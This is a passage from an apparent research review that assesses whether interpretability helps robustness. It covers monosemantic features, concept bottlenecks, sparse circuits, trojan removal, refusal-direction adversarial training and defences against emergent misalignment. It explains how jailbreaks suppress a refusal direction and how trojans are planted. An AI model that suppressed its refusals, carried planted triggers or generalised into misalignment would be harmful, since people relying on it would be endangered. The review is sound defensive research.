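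Developers may not want to remove all the overlap anyway. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied networks that store which words occur in passages of internet text. Words that tend to occur together got overlapping directions, which helped the network because each active feature reinforced others that were likely to be present. Some overlap is therefore useful in language, where so much is correlated, and a model without it would probably be worse at its task. The derivation, however, treats every overlap as a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

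Finally, many jailbreaks work through the meaning of the prompt. A user wraps a harmful request in a story or presents it as part of a safety exercise, and the model represents the story or exercise correctly. In the derivation's terms, the user raises the relevant features directly, without needing the hundred irrelevant ones. A model with no superposition could still fail this way, because the failure comes from how the model uses correctly represented features.

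## Models trained to have interpretable features

Experiments on toy networks left open how making features easier to interpret affects a real network. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this question on image classifiers. Monosemantic features had reduced accuracy in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, and researchers mostly assumed they would do so elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues argue that such features also help when data are noisy or scarce.

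### Two routes to monosemantic features

Both routes build on contrastive learning, which trains an image network without labels. The network receives two altered copies of one photograph and is trained to give them similar feature vectors, and to give other photographs different ones. In the ordinary version, features can be negative, so a single dimension can represent cats at +1 and trucks at −1. This separates the two groups well but makes the dimension polysemantic.

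Non-negative contrastive learning passes the features through a ReLU first, so that none is below zero. Training then minimises the average of

$$-\log \frac{e^{f_+(x)\cdot f_+(x^+)}}{e^{f_+(x)\cdot f_+(x^+)}+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} e^{f_+(x)\cdot f_+(x_i^-)}}$$

where f₊(x) is the non-negative feature vector of one copy, x⁺ is the other copy, and the xᵢ⁻ are M other photographs. The dot product of two vectors measures their similarity. Without negative values it cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only if the two images have no active feature in common. Cats and trucks therefore need separate dimensions, and most features are zero for any given image.

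In the other approach, Zhang and colleagues left the pretrained network unchanged, fitted a sparse autoencoder to its output that kept only the 256 largest latents for each image, and trained a classifier on those latents. This makes the autoencoder part of the model, whereas most researchers use one only to inspect a model. The autoencoder seems to have had at most 2,048 latents, the number of dimensions in its input. If the network represented more features than that, they could not each have had a separate latent.

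To measure monosemanticity, Zhang and colleagues took the images that activate a feature and calculated what share belong to the most common class among them. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the average share was 1.0% (chance level) for ordinary features, 7.2% for the autoencoder and 12.3% for non-negative learning. So even with non-negative learning, about seven in eight of the images that activate a typical feature come from other classes. The measure understates the monosemanticity of features that cut across classes, such as one for wheels, but it is still fairer to call these networks "more monosemantic" than "monosemantic".

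### Wrong labels, altered images and small datasets

Zhang and colleagues froze each network, randomly changed 90% of the training labels, and trained a linear classifier on the network's features. With 100 classes, the 10% of labels that stay correct still outnumber any particular wrong label by 11 to 1, so a classifier can do well if it learns the overall pattern but will do badly if it memorises individual labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100. The classifier learned from correct labels in every row except the second.

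| Test | Ordinary features | Non-negative learning | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 66.8 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| 90% of training labels wrong | 34.4 | 48.1 | 45.9 |
| Strong random noise on test images | 28.9 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| Sketches | 23.5 | 25.2 | 24.4 |
| Stylised images | 16.5 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Corrupted images | 31.7 | 33.6 | 32.5 |

The monosemantic features barely reduced accuracy on clean data here, although non-negative learning lost about two points on CIFAR-100, a smaller-scale image dataset. The gains were large only when the labels were very bad. With 30% of the labels wrong, non-negative learning was ahead by 3.7 points and the autoencoder by only 0.6.

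Wrong labels are also a problem of training, while the argument for safety concerns how a finished model handles unfamiliar inputs. On altered test images the gains were much smaller, at two to four points for non-negative learning and one or two for the autoencoder. The autoencoder's results may have little to do with whether its features are meaningful. It gives the classifier 256 nonzero numbers per image instead of about 2,048, which leaves less room to memorise wrong labels, but an altered image still passes through the same network as before.

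Results on small datasets fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on a tenth of the labelled images, with and without a ReLU on the features. The ReLU lowered accuracy on the training images from 88.5% to 83.6% but raised it on new images from 49.2% to 52.9%. With the full dataset, the gain on new images was only 0.5 points. They describe monosemantic fine-tuning as a regulariser, a method that limits overfitting. They did not test ordinary features with a stronger conventional regulariser, so it's hard to say whether interpretability contributed anything beyond sparsity.

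They do offer some evidence that it did. When they trained a classifier on ordinary features with 90% wrong labels, the strongest feature in correctly classified images was more monosemantic than in misclassified ones, at 22.5% against 14.9%. Accuracy was highest for boathouses, whose top feature responded only to boathouses, and lowest for jeans, whose top feature responded to several classes. But photographs of boathouses may look more alike than photographs of jeans, which would make boathouses both easier to classify and more likely to get a feature of their own.

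Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation, which doesn't hold up. It uses two features, x₁ and x₂, and a label that depends on whether x₁ is larger. The monosemantic representation is x₁ alone and the polysemantic one is x₁ − x₂. They measure how well a representation separates the two classes with

$$J=\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_0|}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1},$$

where μ₀ and μ₁ are its means in the two classes and σ₀ and σ₁ its standard deviations. With correct labels, J is 6.2 for the monosemantic representation and 10.2 for the polysemantic one. Once a quarter of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic one moves ahead, by 2.10 to 2.09.

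However, J depends on the units. Halving every value of x₁ − x₂ doubles its J and makes it the higher of the two again, although a classifier could learn the same things from the halved values. Dividing by the square root of σ₀σ₁ removes this dependence. The polysemantic representation then scores 0.88, against 0.65 for the other, when a quarter of the labels are wrong, and it scores higher at every noise rate below one half. This is expected, because the sign of x₁ − x₂ is the right answer.

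A larger toy experiment is more supportive. With 40 features and 20 dimensions, networks without superposition were 31% accurate after training on 90% wrong labels, compared with 26% for networks with superposition. With correct labels and clean inputs, they were less accurate, at 50% compared with 58%, so Zhang and colleagues' own toy model shows the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy that they dispute.

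### MonoLoRA

Zhang and colleagues' experiment on a language model concerns a practical problem. Fine-tuning a chat model on new data can weaken its safety training, even when the data are harmless. The standard cheap method, LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it. For an input x, the layer then outputs W₀x + ABx. The formula for the new method, MonoLoRA, appears in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' 2024 preprint of *Beyond Interpretability*:

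$$y = W_0x+\sigma(A\,\sigma(B\,\sigma(x))),$$

where σ is a ReLU. The ReLUs set many of the values inside the update to zero, and they stop the update from lowering any of the layer's outputs.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an older Meta model, on SST2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and separately on Dolly, a collection of instructions and responses. They then used two safety classifiers, ShieldGemma and Beavertails, to score the model's answers to a set of safety prompts for harm. Higher task scores and lower harm scores are better.

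| Data and method | Task score | ShieldGemma harm score | Beavertails harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, before fine-tuning | 88.65 | 4.83 | 20.90 |
| SST2, LoRA | 92.78 | 7.90 | 20.60 |
| SST2, MonoLoRA | 94.84 | 3.53 | 20.00 |
| Dolly, before fine-tuning | 10.21 | 4.83 | 20.90 |
| Dolly, LoRA | 14.08 | 6.12 | 23.80 |
| Dolly, MonoLoRA | 14.48 | 6.04 | 22.60 |

On SST2, MonoLoRA did better at the task than LoRA and, by ShieldGemma's scores, left the model safer than it was before fine-tuning. But by the Beavertails scores, ordinary LoRA had not made the model less safe on SST2, so there was no damage to prevent. Dolly is closer to what a company would use to adapt a chatbot. On Dolly, MonoLoRA prevented about 40% of the loss in safety by the Beavertails scores, but only 6% by ShieldGemma's. These are single scores without error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

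It is also unclear whether MonoLoRA made the model easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used sparsity as a proxy for monosemanticity and found that 37% to 46% of the values inside the update were zero. But ReLUs produce zeros whether or not the nonzero values mean anything to people, and nobody tried to label those values.

The paper's claims became narrower between the preprint and the published version. According to the preprint's abstract, monosemantic features bring "concrete gains in model performance" and more robust decision boundaries. The published abstract limits the gains to "robustness-related tasks" and the better boundaries to those "under noise". The narrower wording is more accurate, but the claim about robustness covers only noise, shifts in the data, small datasets and fine-tuning. None of the tests includes an adversary, and a four-point gain against random noise is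 weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

### An interpretable music model under attack

Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, tested a model that predicts which emotions a piece of music expresses against an adversary. Their interpretable model, a concept bottleneck, first rates a clip on seven qualities that musicians recognise, such as dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and then computes eight emotion ratings as weighted sums of those seven numbers. Anyone can therefore see how much dissonance contributed to a prediction of fear.

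Hoedt and colleagues compared the interpretable model with two black-box models. One predicts emotions directly, and the other has the same seven-number bottleneck but no training on what the numbers should mean. They also trained adversarial versions of both black boxes. The emotion data came from 360 film-soundtrack clips. They held out a tenth of the clips for testing and trained each model ten times. On clean clips, the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.67 for the interpretable model, 0.73 and 0.70 for the black boxes, and 0.67 and 0.66 for their adversarially trained versions.

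The attack took up to 1,000 gradient steps to push the predictions as far as possible from the true ratings while keeping every change to the input very small. It increased the error of both black-box models much more than the interpretable model's, which was about as robust as the adversarially trained models. The differences between the interpretable model and the black-box models were highly significant in a t-test (t = 13.0 and 12.1). Hoedt and colleagues show the increases in error only in a plot, and for some emotions, including anger, the differences between the models looked smaller.

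The black box with an untrained bottleneck is a valuable control because it rules out the shape of the network as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the extra data. To learn the seven qualities, the interpretable model trained on 5,000 annotated clips, about 14 times as many as the black boxes had. Training on more music may have made it robust regardless of what its seven numbers meant. A better control would be to train the same network on the same 5,000 clips with a target that people can't interpret.

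The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The t-tests have 359 degrees of freedom, which suggests that they treat 36 test clips in ten runs as 360 independent results, but the ten results for each clip are not independent. Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model and one task. Their study is still the most direct test here of whether an interpretable design withstands an attacker, and its result favours the shared-cause claim.

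### Language models with labelled concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built the same kind of bottleneck into language models. For classification, they had ChatGPT propose a few hundred concepts for each dataset, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. They then scored every text for each concept using a sentence-embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They trained one neuron per concept to match these scores and a linear layer to classify texts from those neurons alone. On four datasets, accuracy was within about half a percentage point of an ordinary fine-tuned model's.

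This makes a simple kind of repair possible. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" neuron, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of them did complain about prices. The other 564 reviews apparently changed for some other reason, so even a neuron trained to have a single meaning can affect cases outside it. (Other researchers switch off concepts during fine-tuning, to prevent a model from generalising badly.)

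Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything a text might need to express. Sun and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a few labelled neurons, such as one each for world, sport, business and technology news, and placed a layer of unlabelled neurons beside them. To keep the labelled concepts out of the unlabelled layer, they trained a classifier to detect them there and trained the layer to make the classifier fail. With this step, turning up a concept neuron produced text on that concept in 76% to 95% of samples, depending on the dataset, compared with 21% to 69% without it.

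The effect on fluency is harder to judge. Sun and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. Their model's text had higher perplexity than an ordinary fine-tuned model's for restaurant reviews (13.0 versus 6.6) and news (18.3 versus 12.5), but slightly lower perplexity for encyclopedia entries. They consider such differences unimportant because the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can reach about 500, which is a lenient standard given that perplexity nearly doubled for restaurant reviews.

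Sun and colleagues also trained a chatbot with four labelled neurons, two that detect harmless and harmful requests and two that control the response. It classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and setting the response neurons worked 91% of the time. Both figures are averages over ordinary test prompts. The paper reports no tests with jailbreaks or data unlike the training data, so it is unknown whether the detector would still work against a user trying to evade it. Setting the response neurons failed 9% of the time even without an attacker, so it would also be a poor final safeguard. Most of what the model computes is still as hard to interpret as before, because the unlabelled layer carries everything except the chosen concepts.

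### Constraining the whole network

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) describes an earlier design that constrains every layer of a pretrained language model. It replaces each constrained activation vector with the sum of the k most similar vectors, called codes, from a learned codebook, where k is small. Each code is either on or off, so researchers don't have to interpret weak activations.

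Tamkin and colleagues first tried this on a small network that had to track which of 100 states a simple machine was in. Codes identified the states with 97% precision, compared with 71% for the best single neurons. Swapping one state's codes for another's changed the network's predictions to match the new state. But the version they studied, which allowed only one code at each point, produced valid moves 64% of the time, down from 97% without codebooks.

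In a language model with 410 million parameters, limiting each attention head to eight codes reduced next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text from 50.5% to 46.7%. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters did equally well, so the limit lowered accuracy about as much as removing three-fifths of the parameters. On the Stanford AI Lab website, the team acknowledged that many of the larger model's codes look uninterpretable at a glance.

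Tamkin and colleagues did not measure robustness, but their design could affect it. A disturbance too small to change which codes are selected would not change that component's output, while a slightly larger one would replace a whole code. The model might therefore resist small disturbances better than an ordinary model but fail more abruptly under larger ones.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained the weights instead of the activations. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. They trained these models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string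 with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues disabled everything outside a circuit, but it did much worse when they disabled only the circuit. Few explanations of language models have passed such a strict test, but each of the three circuits took about a day's work to interpret by hand and covers one narrow task.

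Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use, partly because hardware is designed for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and suggest using them to study dense models instead. In early experiments, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model's choice of quotation mark also changed.

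People may not understand a whole model even if its circuits are small. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how many individual weights have a simple explanation. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested each rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

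Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a rule that passed reliably for about 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model, compared with 0.4% in the dense model Pythia-70M. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same architecture and training data, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. They call these weights robustly interpretable, meaning that the explanations hold on further text of the same kind. They did not test whether the models behave robustly. The other 85% of nonzero weights are what matter for the guarantee claim, because any of them could affect the model's behavior on an unusual input.

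Gao and colleagues did not systematically compare the robustness of sparse and dense models either, but they used one of their circuits to find a failure. The model's task is to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The model measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checking whether the result exceeds a threshold. But two open brackets among 100 tokens give the same average as one among 50. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted, and confirmed, that a long enough nested list would look flat to the model and that a stray open bracket in an earlier comment would make a flat list look nested.

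This is good evidence for the prediction claim, since the researchers worked out from the mechanism which unfamiliar inputs would make the model fail. It also counts against a strong form of the shared-cause claim, because the circuit was unusually easy to read but still fragile. It relied on averaging, which is a poor way to count brackets. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so sparse training did not create the weakness, though it did not remove it either. Removing it would require changing the training data or the mechanism, and Gao and colleagues did not attempt either.

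## Training against failures in a model's internal representations

If the repair claim is right, developers could remove a flaw like the one Gao and colleagues found in their model's bracket circuit. Developers usually repair a model by collecting inputs on which it fails and training it to answer them correctly. This helps only with failures that someone has already triggered.

Several teams have since tried to train against failures in a model's internal representations. Some of their methods are automated and need only access to the model's activations and gradients. Others require someone to know which part of the model matters, such as the direction in its activations that governs refusal. Anyone who has a model's weights has that access, so only gains that depend on knowing which part matters are evidence that interpretability helps.

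### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

Latent adversarial training requires no knowledge of a model's features. Ordinary adversarial training, the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues, perturbs the input. The latent version perturbs the activations at one hidden layer instead. Let f be the layers up to that point and g the layers after it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the objective as

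$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

For each training example, a gradient search finds the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that most degrades the output. Training then adjusts the weights so that the output stays correct.

The method is meant for failures like trojans, which are hidden rules that someone plants in a model by tampering with its training data. For example, a trojan might make the model produce a certain string when it sees a certain keyword. A developer who doesn't know the keyword is very unlikely to find it by searching over text. But the keyword can affect the output only by changing the model's activations, and perturbing the activations might cause a similar change without the keyword.

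This can go wrong in two ways. The search may waste compute on activations that no input can produce. Or the activations that a trojan produces may lie further than ε from any ordinary ones, in which case training never includes them.

Casper and colleagues trained several models to contain eight trojans each, then trained the models further on clean data, without using the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random perturbations of the activations. For each method, they tried many settings and plotted the best robustness they achieved at each level of performance on clean data.

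In an image classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, latent adversarial training gave the best trade-off against both the trojans and 18 types of attack that it had not trained on. Its improvement in the area under the trade-off curve was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training, both for the new attacks and for trojans triggered by a small patch. For trojans triggered by natural features of a photograph, it was only 1.5% greater. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the network more vulnerable to the new attacks.

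In language models the gains were smaller and less consistent. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the improvements were about 1% greater than with ordinary adversarial training, and the other methods did better at some points on the curve. Casper and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7b-chat on two collections of conversations. Latent adversarial training removed the same trojans more effectively with one collection and less effectively with the other. With some settings, all three methods entrenched the trojans, making the models more likely to produce the planted strings. A developer who didn't know about a trojan couldn't notice this.

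The comparison for language is also narrower than the word "input" suggests. A token can't be changed by a small amount, so the "input" attacks altered the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the network. The experiment therefore compared perturbations there with perturbations three or four layers later.

Human understanding of the model's internals contributed almost nothing to these results. The gradient search did better than random noise on images, but that shows only that access to the internals is useful. People had to choose the layer and the size of the perturbation, and they chose the layer by trying several and keeping one that did well on clean data and under attack. For an unforeseen failure, they would have no score under attack to guide that choice. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the layer and that the perturbation size is hard to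 interpret. Knowing which layers represent a relevant concept, and how far real inputs move that representation, might help with both choices.

A follow-up, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), targets a particular behaviour. Developers search for perturbations that push the model towards a specified harmful response, and train it to give a harmless one despite them. This usually requires a harmful and a harmless response to each prompt, so developers have to know what behaviour they want to prevent, but they still don't need an input that causes it.

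### Learning to refuse without the refusal direction

Refusal is the best-known case in which researchers have identified an internal factor and then trained against its failure. The single direction that largely controls it, which Arditi and colleagues identified in 2024, is easy to calculate. A researcher averages the model's activations over a set of harmful requests and subtracts the average over harmless ones:

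$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, asked whether jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, successful jailbreaks of four quite different kinds all moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. When Yu and colleagues reset the activations along the refusal direction to their usual level for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Knowing about this direction can also help attackers who have a model's weights.

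Their defence, ReFAT, simulates this failure during training. In about half of the training steps, it subtracts r from the activations of harmful requests in the later layers and trains the model to refuse anyway. After the subtraction, the average activations of harmful requests match those of harmless ones, so the model has to learn to recognise harm from other evidence. The direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It does not subtract r when the finished model is in use.

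Yu and colleagues tested the models on 400 harmful requests. In the table, the second and third columns give the average and highest success rates, in per cent, across the four kinds of jailbreak. The fourth gives the success rate when the researchers directly removed the refusal direction. The fifth shows how often the model answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a low number means over-refusal.

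| Model and training | Average jailbreak | Most successful jailbreak | Direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 16.6 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 97.2 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 16.5 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 96.4 |
| Adversarial prompts | 12.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 90.2 |
| Perturbed token vectors | 9.2 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 96.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.0 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 98.0 |
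| ReFAT | 7.8 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 97.6 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 70.9 | 77.4 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 41.6 | 57.5 | 70.0 | 88.4 |
| Adversarial prompts | 27.2 | 39.5 | 44.6 | 80.0 |
| Perturbed token vectors | 27.0 | 45.7 | 67.2 | 83.6 |
| ReFAT | 18.4 | 28.5 | 21.1 | 88.4 |

Ordinary refusal training used the same refusal examples as ReFAT but did not change the activations. It barely reduced jailbreak success on Llama 3, so ReFAT's gains come from removing the direction rather than from extra examples of refusal. ReFAT also caused little over-refusal. Results on Gemma were similar, with the success rate of the most effective jailbreak falling from 61.4% to 11.6%.

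Methods that search for a harmful perturbation by gradient are the fairest comparison for judging what understanding adds. ReFAT skips this search because Yu and colleagues already know a direction that matters. Models trained with ReFAT were more robust on most measures, and the training took much less computation. For every forward and backward pass of ordinary training, ReFAT needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, whereas perturbing token vectors or hidden activations needs 11 of each. Training on adversarial prompts needs 2,566 forward passes.

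Some of the advantage may come from tuning, since Yu and colleagues tried several settings for ReFAT and mostly used the published defaults for the other methods. Another team had released the Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, so its training data may also have differed. That model resisted two of the four jailbreaks better than the ReFAT model did. Without any jailbreak, it gave harmful responses to 3.3% of the requests, compared with 7.6% for ReFAT.

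Yu and colleagues showed that disturbing the model along the refusal direction, as measured in the last few layers, weakens refusal more than nearly all of 99 random disturbances of the same size. But they did not train a control model with random directions removed, so it is unclear how much of the robustness depends on having the right direction and how much comes from training the model to refuse under any large disturbance.

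The method also requires little knowledge of the model. Researchers had to think of refusal as a concept, collect labelled requests and discover that the resulting direction controls behaviour, but they didn't have to know how the model computes the direction or what other evidence of harm it uses after training. The remaining failures reflect this gap. Many occurred when the model answered in a language other than English or in colloquial English, unlike the requests that defined the direction. The most successful jailbreak still worked on 13% of requests for Llama 3 and 29% for Mistral, so the training made failures less common but didn't come close to ruling them out.

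### Controlling what fine-tuning teaches

Researchers also use internal directions to control how a model generalises from new training data. Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that can follow from training on narrow bad data such as insecure code. The aim is for the model to learn the narrow task without the broader misalignment. The narrow task is itself undesirable in these experiments, which makes the test demanding because the method has to separate two kinds of bad behaviour that result from training on the same data.

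Two methods from 2025 intervene on activations in opposite ways. Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues, removes the unwanted concept while the model trains. If d is a direction of length one that represents the concept, each activation vector h becomes

$$h - (d^{\top}h)\,d.$$

If developers remove a concept's direction from a model's activations during training, the model can't use that concept to fit the training data, so training is less likely to strengthen it. Developers have to decide beforehand which directions represent something unwanted.

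Preventative steering, from Chen and colleagues, adds the unwanted trait instead. It uses a persona vector, the difference between a model's average activations when prompted to be, say, evil and when prompted to be helpful. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can extract such a vector from a plain description of the trait. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of the vector to the activations. Because the trait is already present, the weights don't need to change to produce it. When the developer stops adding the vector after training, most of the trait should disappear.

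Concept ablation had a clear effect on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares the published results for concept ablation with those of its own method, GRASP. Both columns in the table are percentages. The task score is the share of test prompts on which the model wrote insecure code, as the training data had taught it to, and it was 39.9 before fine-tuning.

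| Method | Did finding the direction need labels? | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation, principal components | Yes | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | Yes | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction, one pass through the data | Yes | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, two passes | Yes | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, two passes | No | 0.0 | 86.2 |
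| GRASP, three passes | No | 0.0 | 92.3 |

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, and standard statistical software can find them. Using them reduced misalignment much more than using the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which researchers developed specifically for interpretability, but it also reduced task performance slightly more.

### Finding the direction without labels

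GRASP did better than concept ablation without anyone labelling a concept. It relies on a guess that fine-tuning reinforces what the training examples have in common. Examples of insecure code differ, since one involves a database and another a hard-coded password, so they push the weights in many directions. If every example is also malicious in the same way, the part of each weight update due to that shared trait points in the same direction and accumulates.

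Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way and calculate the strongest single pattern in the resulting change to each weight matrix. This pattern has the form uvᵀ, where v is the direction the layer reads from and u is the direction it writes to. They then discard the fine-tuned model and start again. At each step of the new training run, they remove the part of the gradient g that would strengthen the pattern:

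$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}.$$

Unlike concept ablation, this leaves the model free to use whatever it had already learned along these directions.

The labelled directions in the table came from the difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used them to block parts of the gradient in the same way as GRASP. With a second pass through the data, misalignment returned in the model trained with labelled directions but not in the one trained with GRASP. In this experiment, the weights of a badly trained model were therefore a better guide to what to block than a labelled concept.

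In a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. Removing the same directions from the activations during training reduced the rate only to 1.3%. Part of GRASP's advantage therefore comes from acting on gradients instead of activations, regardless of where the directions come from.

Human judgement still has a role because GRASP always blocks the strongest pattern, whether or not it is harmful. If the training data had no hidden flavour, the strongest pattern might be part of the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the pattern and decide whether to remove it. That decision requires some interpretation.

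The 0.0% figure also needs caution because it comes from 800 answers to only eight questions. Even if those answers were independent samples from real use, the conventional 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be nearly 0.4%, or nearly four million failures in a billion uses.

### Blocking features and the return of misalignment

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) include a random-feature control, which ReFAT lacks. They began with Llama 3.1 8B and a copy that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice. They looked for sparse autoencoder latents whose activity differed between the two models, then tested each candidate by steering. They kept 20 latents that made the original model misbehave when steered in one direction and made the misaligned copy behave better when steered in the other.

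They then fine-tuned the original model with a penalty whenever one of these latents moved beyond its original level in the harmful direction. For a latent k that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2,$$

where z is the latent's activity and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero as long as the latent stays at or below its original level.

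Ordinary fine-tuning made 40% of answers misaligned. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers after the penalised one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with hardly any loss of coherence. Penalising the same 20 latents also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Averaged over six subjects, it reduced misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by about 4%.

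Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, and penalising the 20 whose activity had changed most, without using the steering tests, helped only partly. This is good evidence that finding the right internal features matters, and that correlation alone doesn't identify them. But although the method depends on knowing what the latents cause, nobody needed to know what they mean, because a program ran the steering tests and another language model judged the answers. The method also needs a misaligned copy to start from, so someone must already have seen the failure.

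Misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data. In one model it reached about 32% after two passes. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. But misalignment disappeared when they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model, so the harmful signal was already present there in some other form. They searched again and found other latents at the same layer that could control misalignment. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower, but it is hard to know when such a list is complete.

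This is a serious problem for the repair claim. Training still rewards whatever fits the data, so blocking one internal route makes the model more likely to learn another. A developer who checked only the original 20 latents would probably have concluded that the repair was still working.

### Defences that ignore the model's internals

These methods need to outperform simpler defences. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared preventative steering with several of them on data about code, law, medicine and security. Preventative steering with an "evil" vector worked very well against emergent misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning and kept answers coherent. But it made the narrow task harder to learn, and in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the task at all. The vector probably spoils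 the model's own answers, which the model learns from in reinforcement learning.

Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model to be evil during training, had similar strengths and weaknesses. It worked well in a 32-billion-parameter model and less well in one with 7 billion. This similarity weakens the case for interpretability, because anyone can write such a prompt without looking inside the model. A penalty on how far the model's outputs drifted from the original model's also prevented misalignment, but it interfered with learning any task that required very different behaviour.

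The best method overall was to mix carefully chosen harmless conversations into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues scored each conversation by how much less probable its answer was under deliberately misaligned models than under an aligned one:

$$s = \frac{\text{loss}_{\text{misaligned}} - \text{loss}_{\text{aligned}}}{\text{loss}_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}.$$

They added the conversations with the highest scores, which are calculated only from output probabilities, and left out refusals because these made the model's other answers less coherent. Randomly chosen conversations prevented less misalignment than the high-scoring ones and damaged coherence more. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their method did better than preventative steering, inoculation prompting and the penalty on drift, but they did not test it against selected conversations, so no experiment has compared the strongest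 method based on internals with the strongest based on data.

An even simpler option is to stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested this on much larger models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. It saved copies of each model during training on insecure code and looked for the last one whose alignment was not significantly worse than that of a model trained on secure code. By then, the models had learned 93% of the task on average, but 75% in one run. Early stopping requires a test that detects the misalignment, and a result that isn't statistically significant could still hide rare failures. The methods based on internals have the same limits, since their developers also used tests of known misbehaviour to choose settings.

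### Repairs on a realistic dataset

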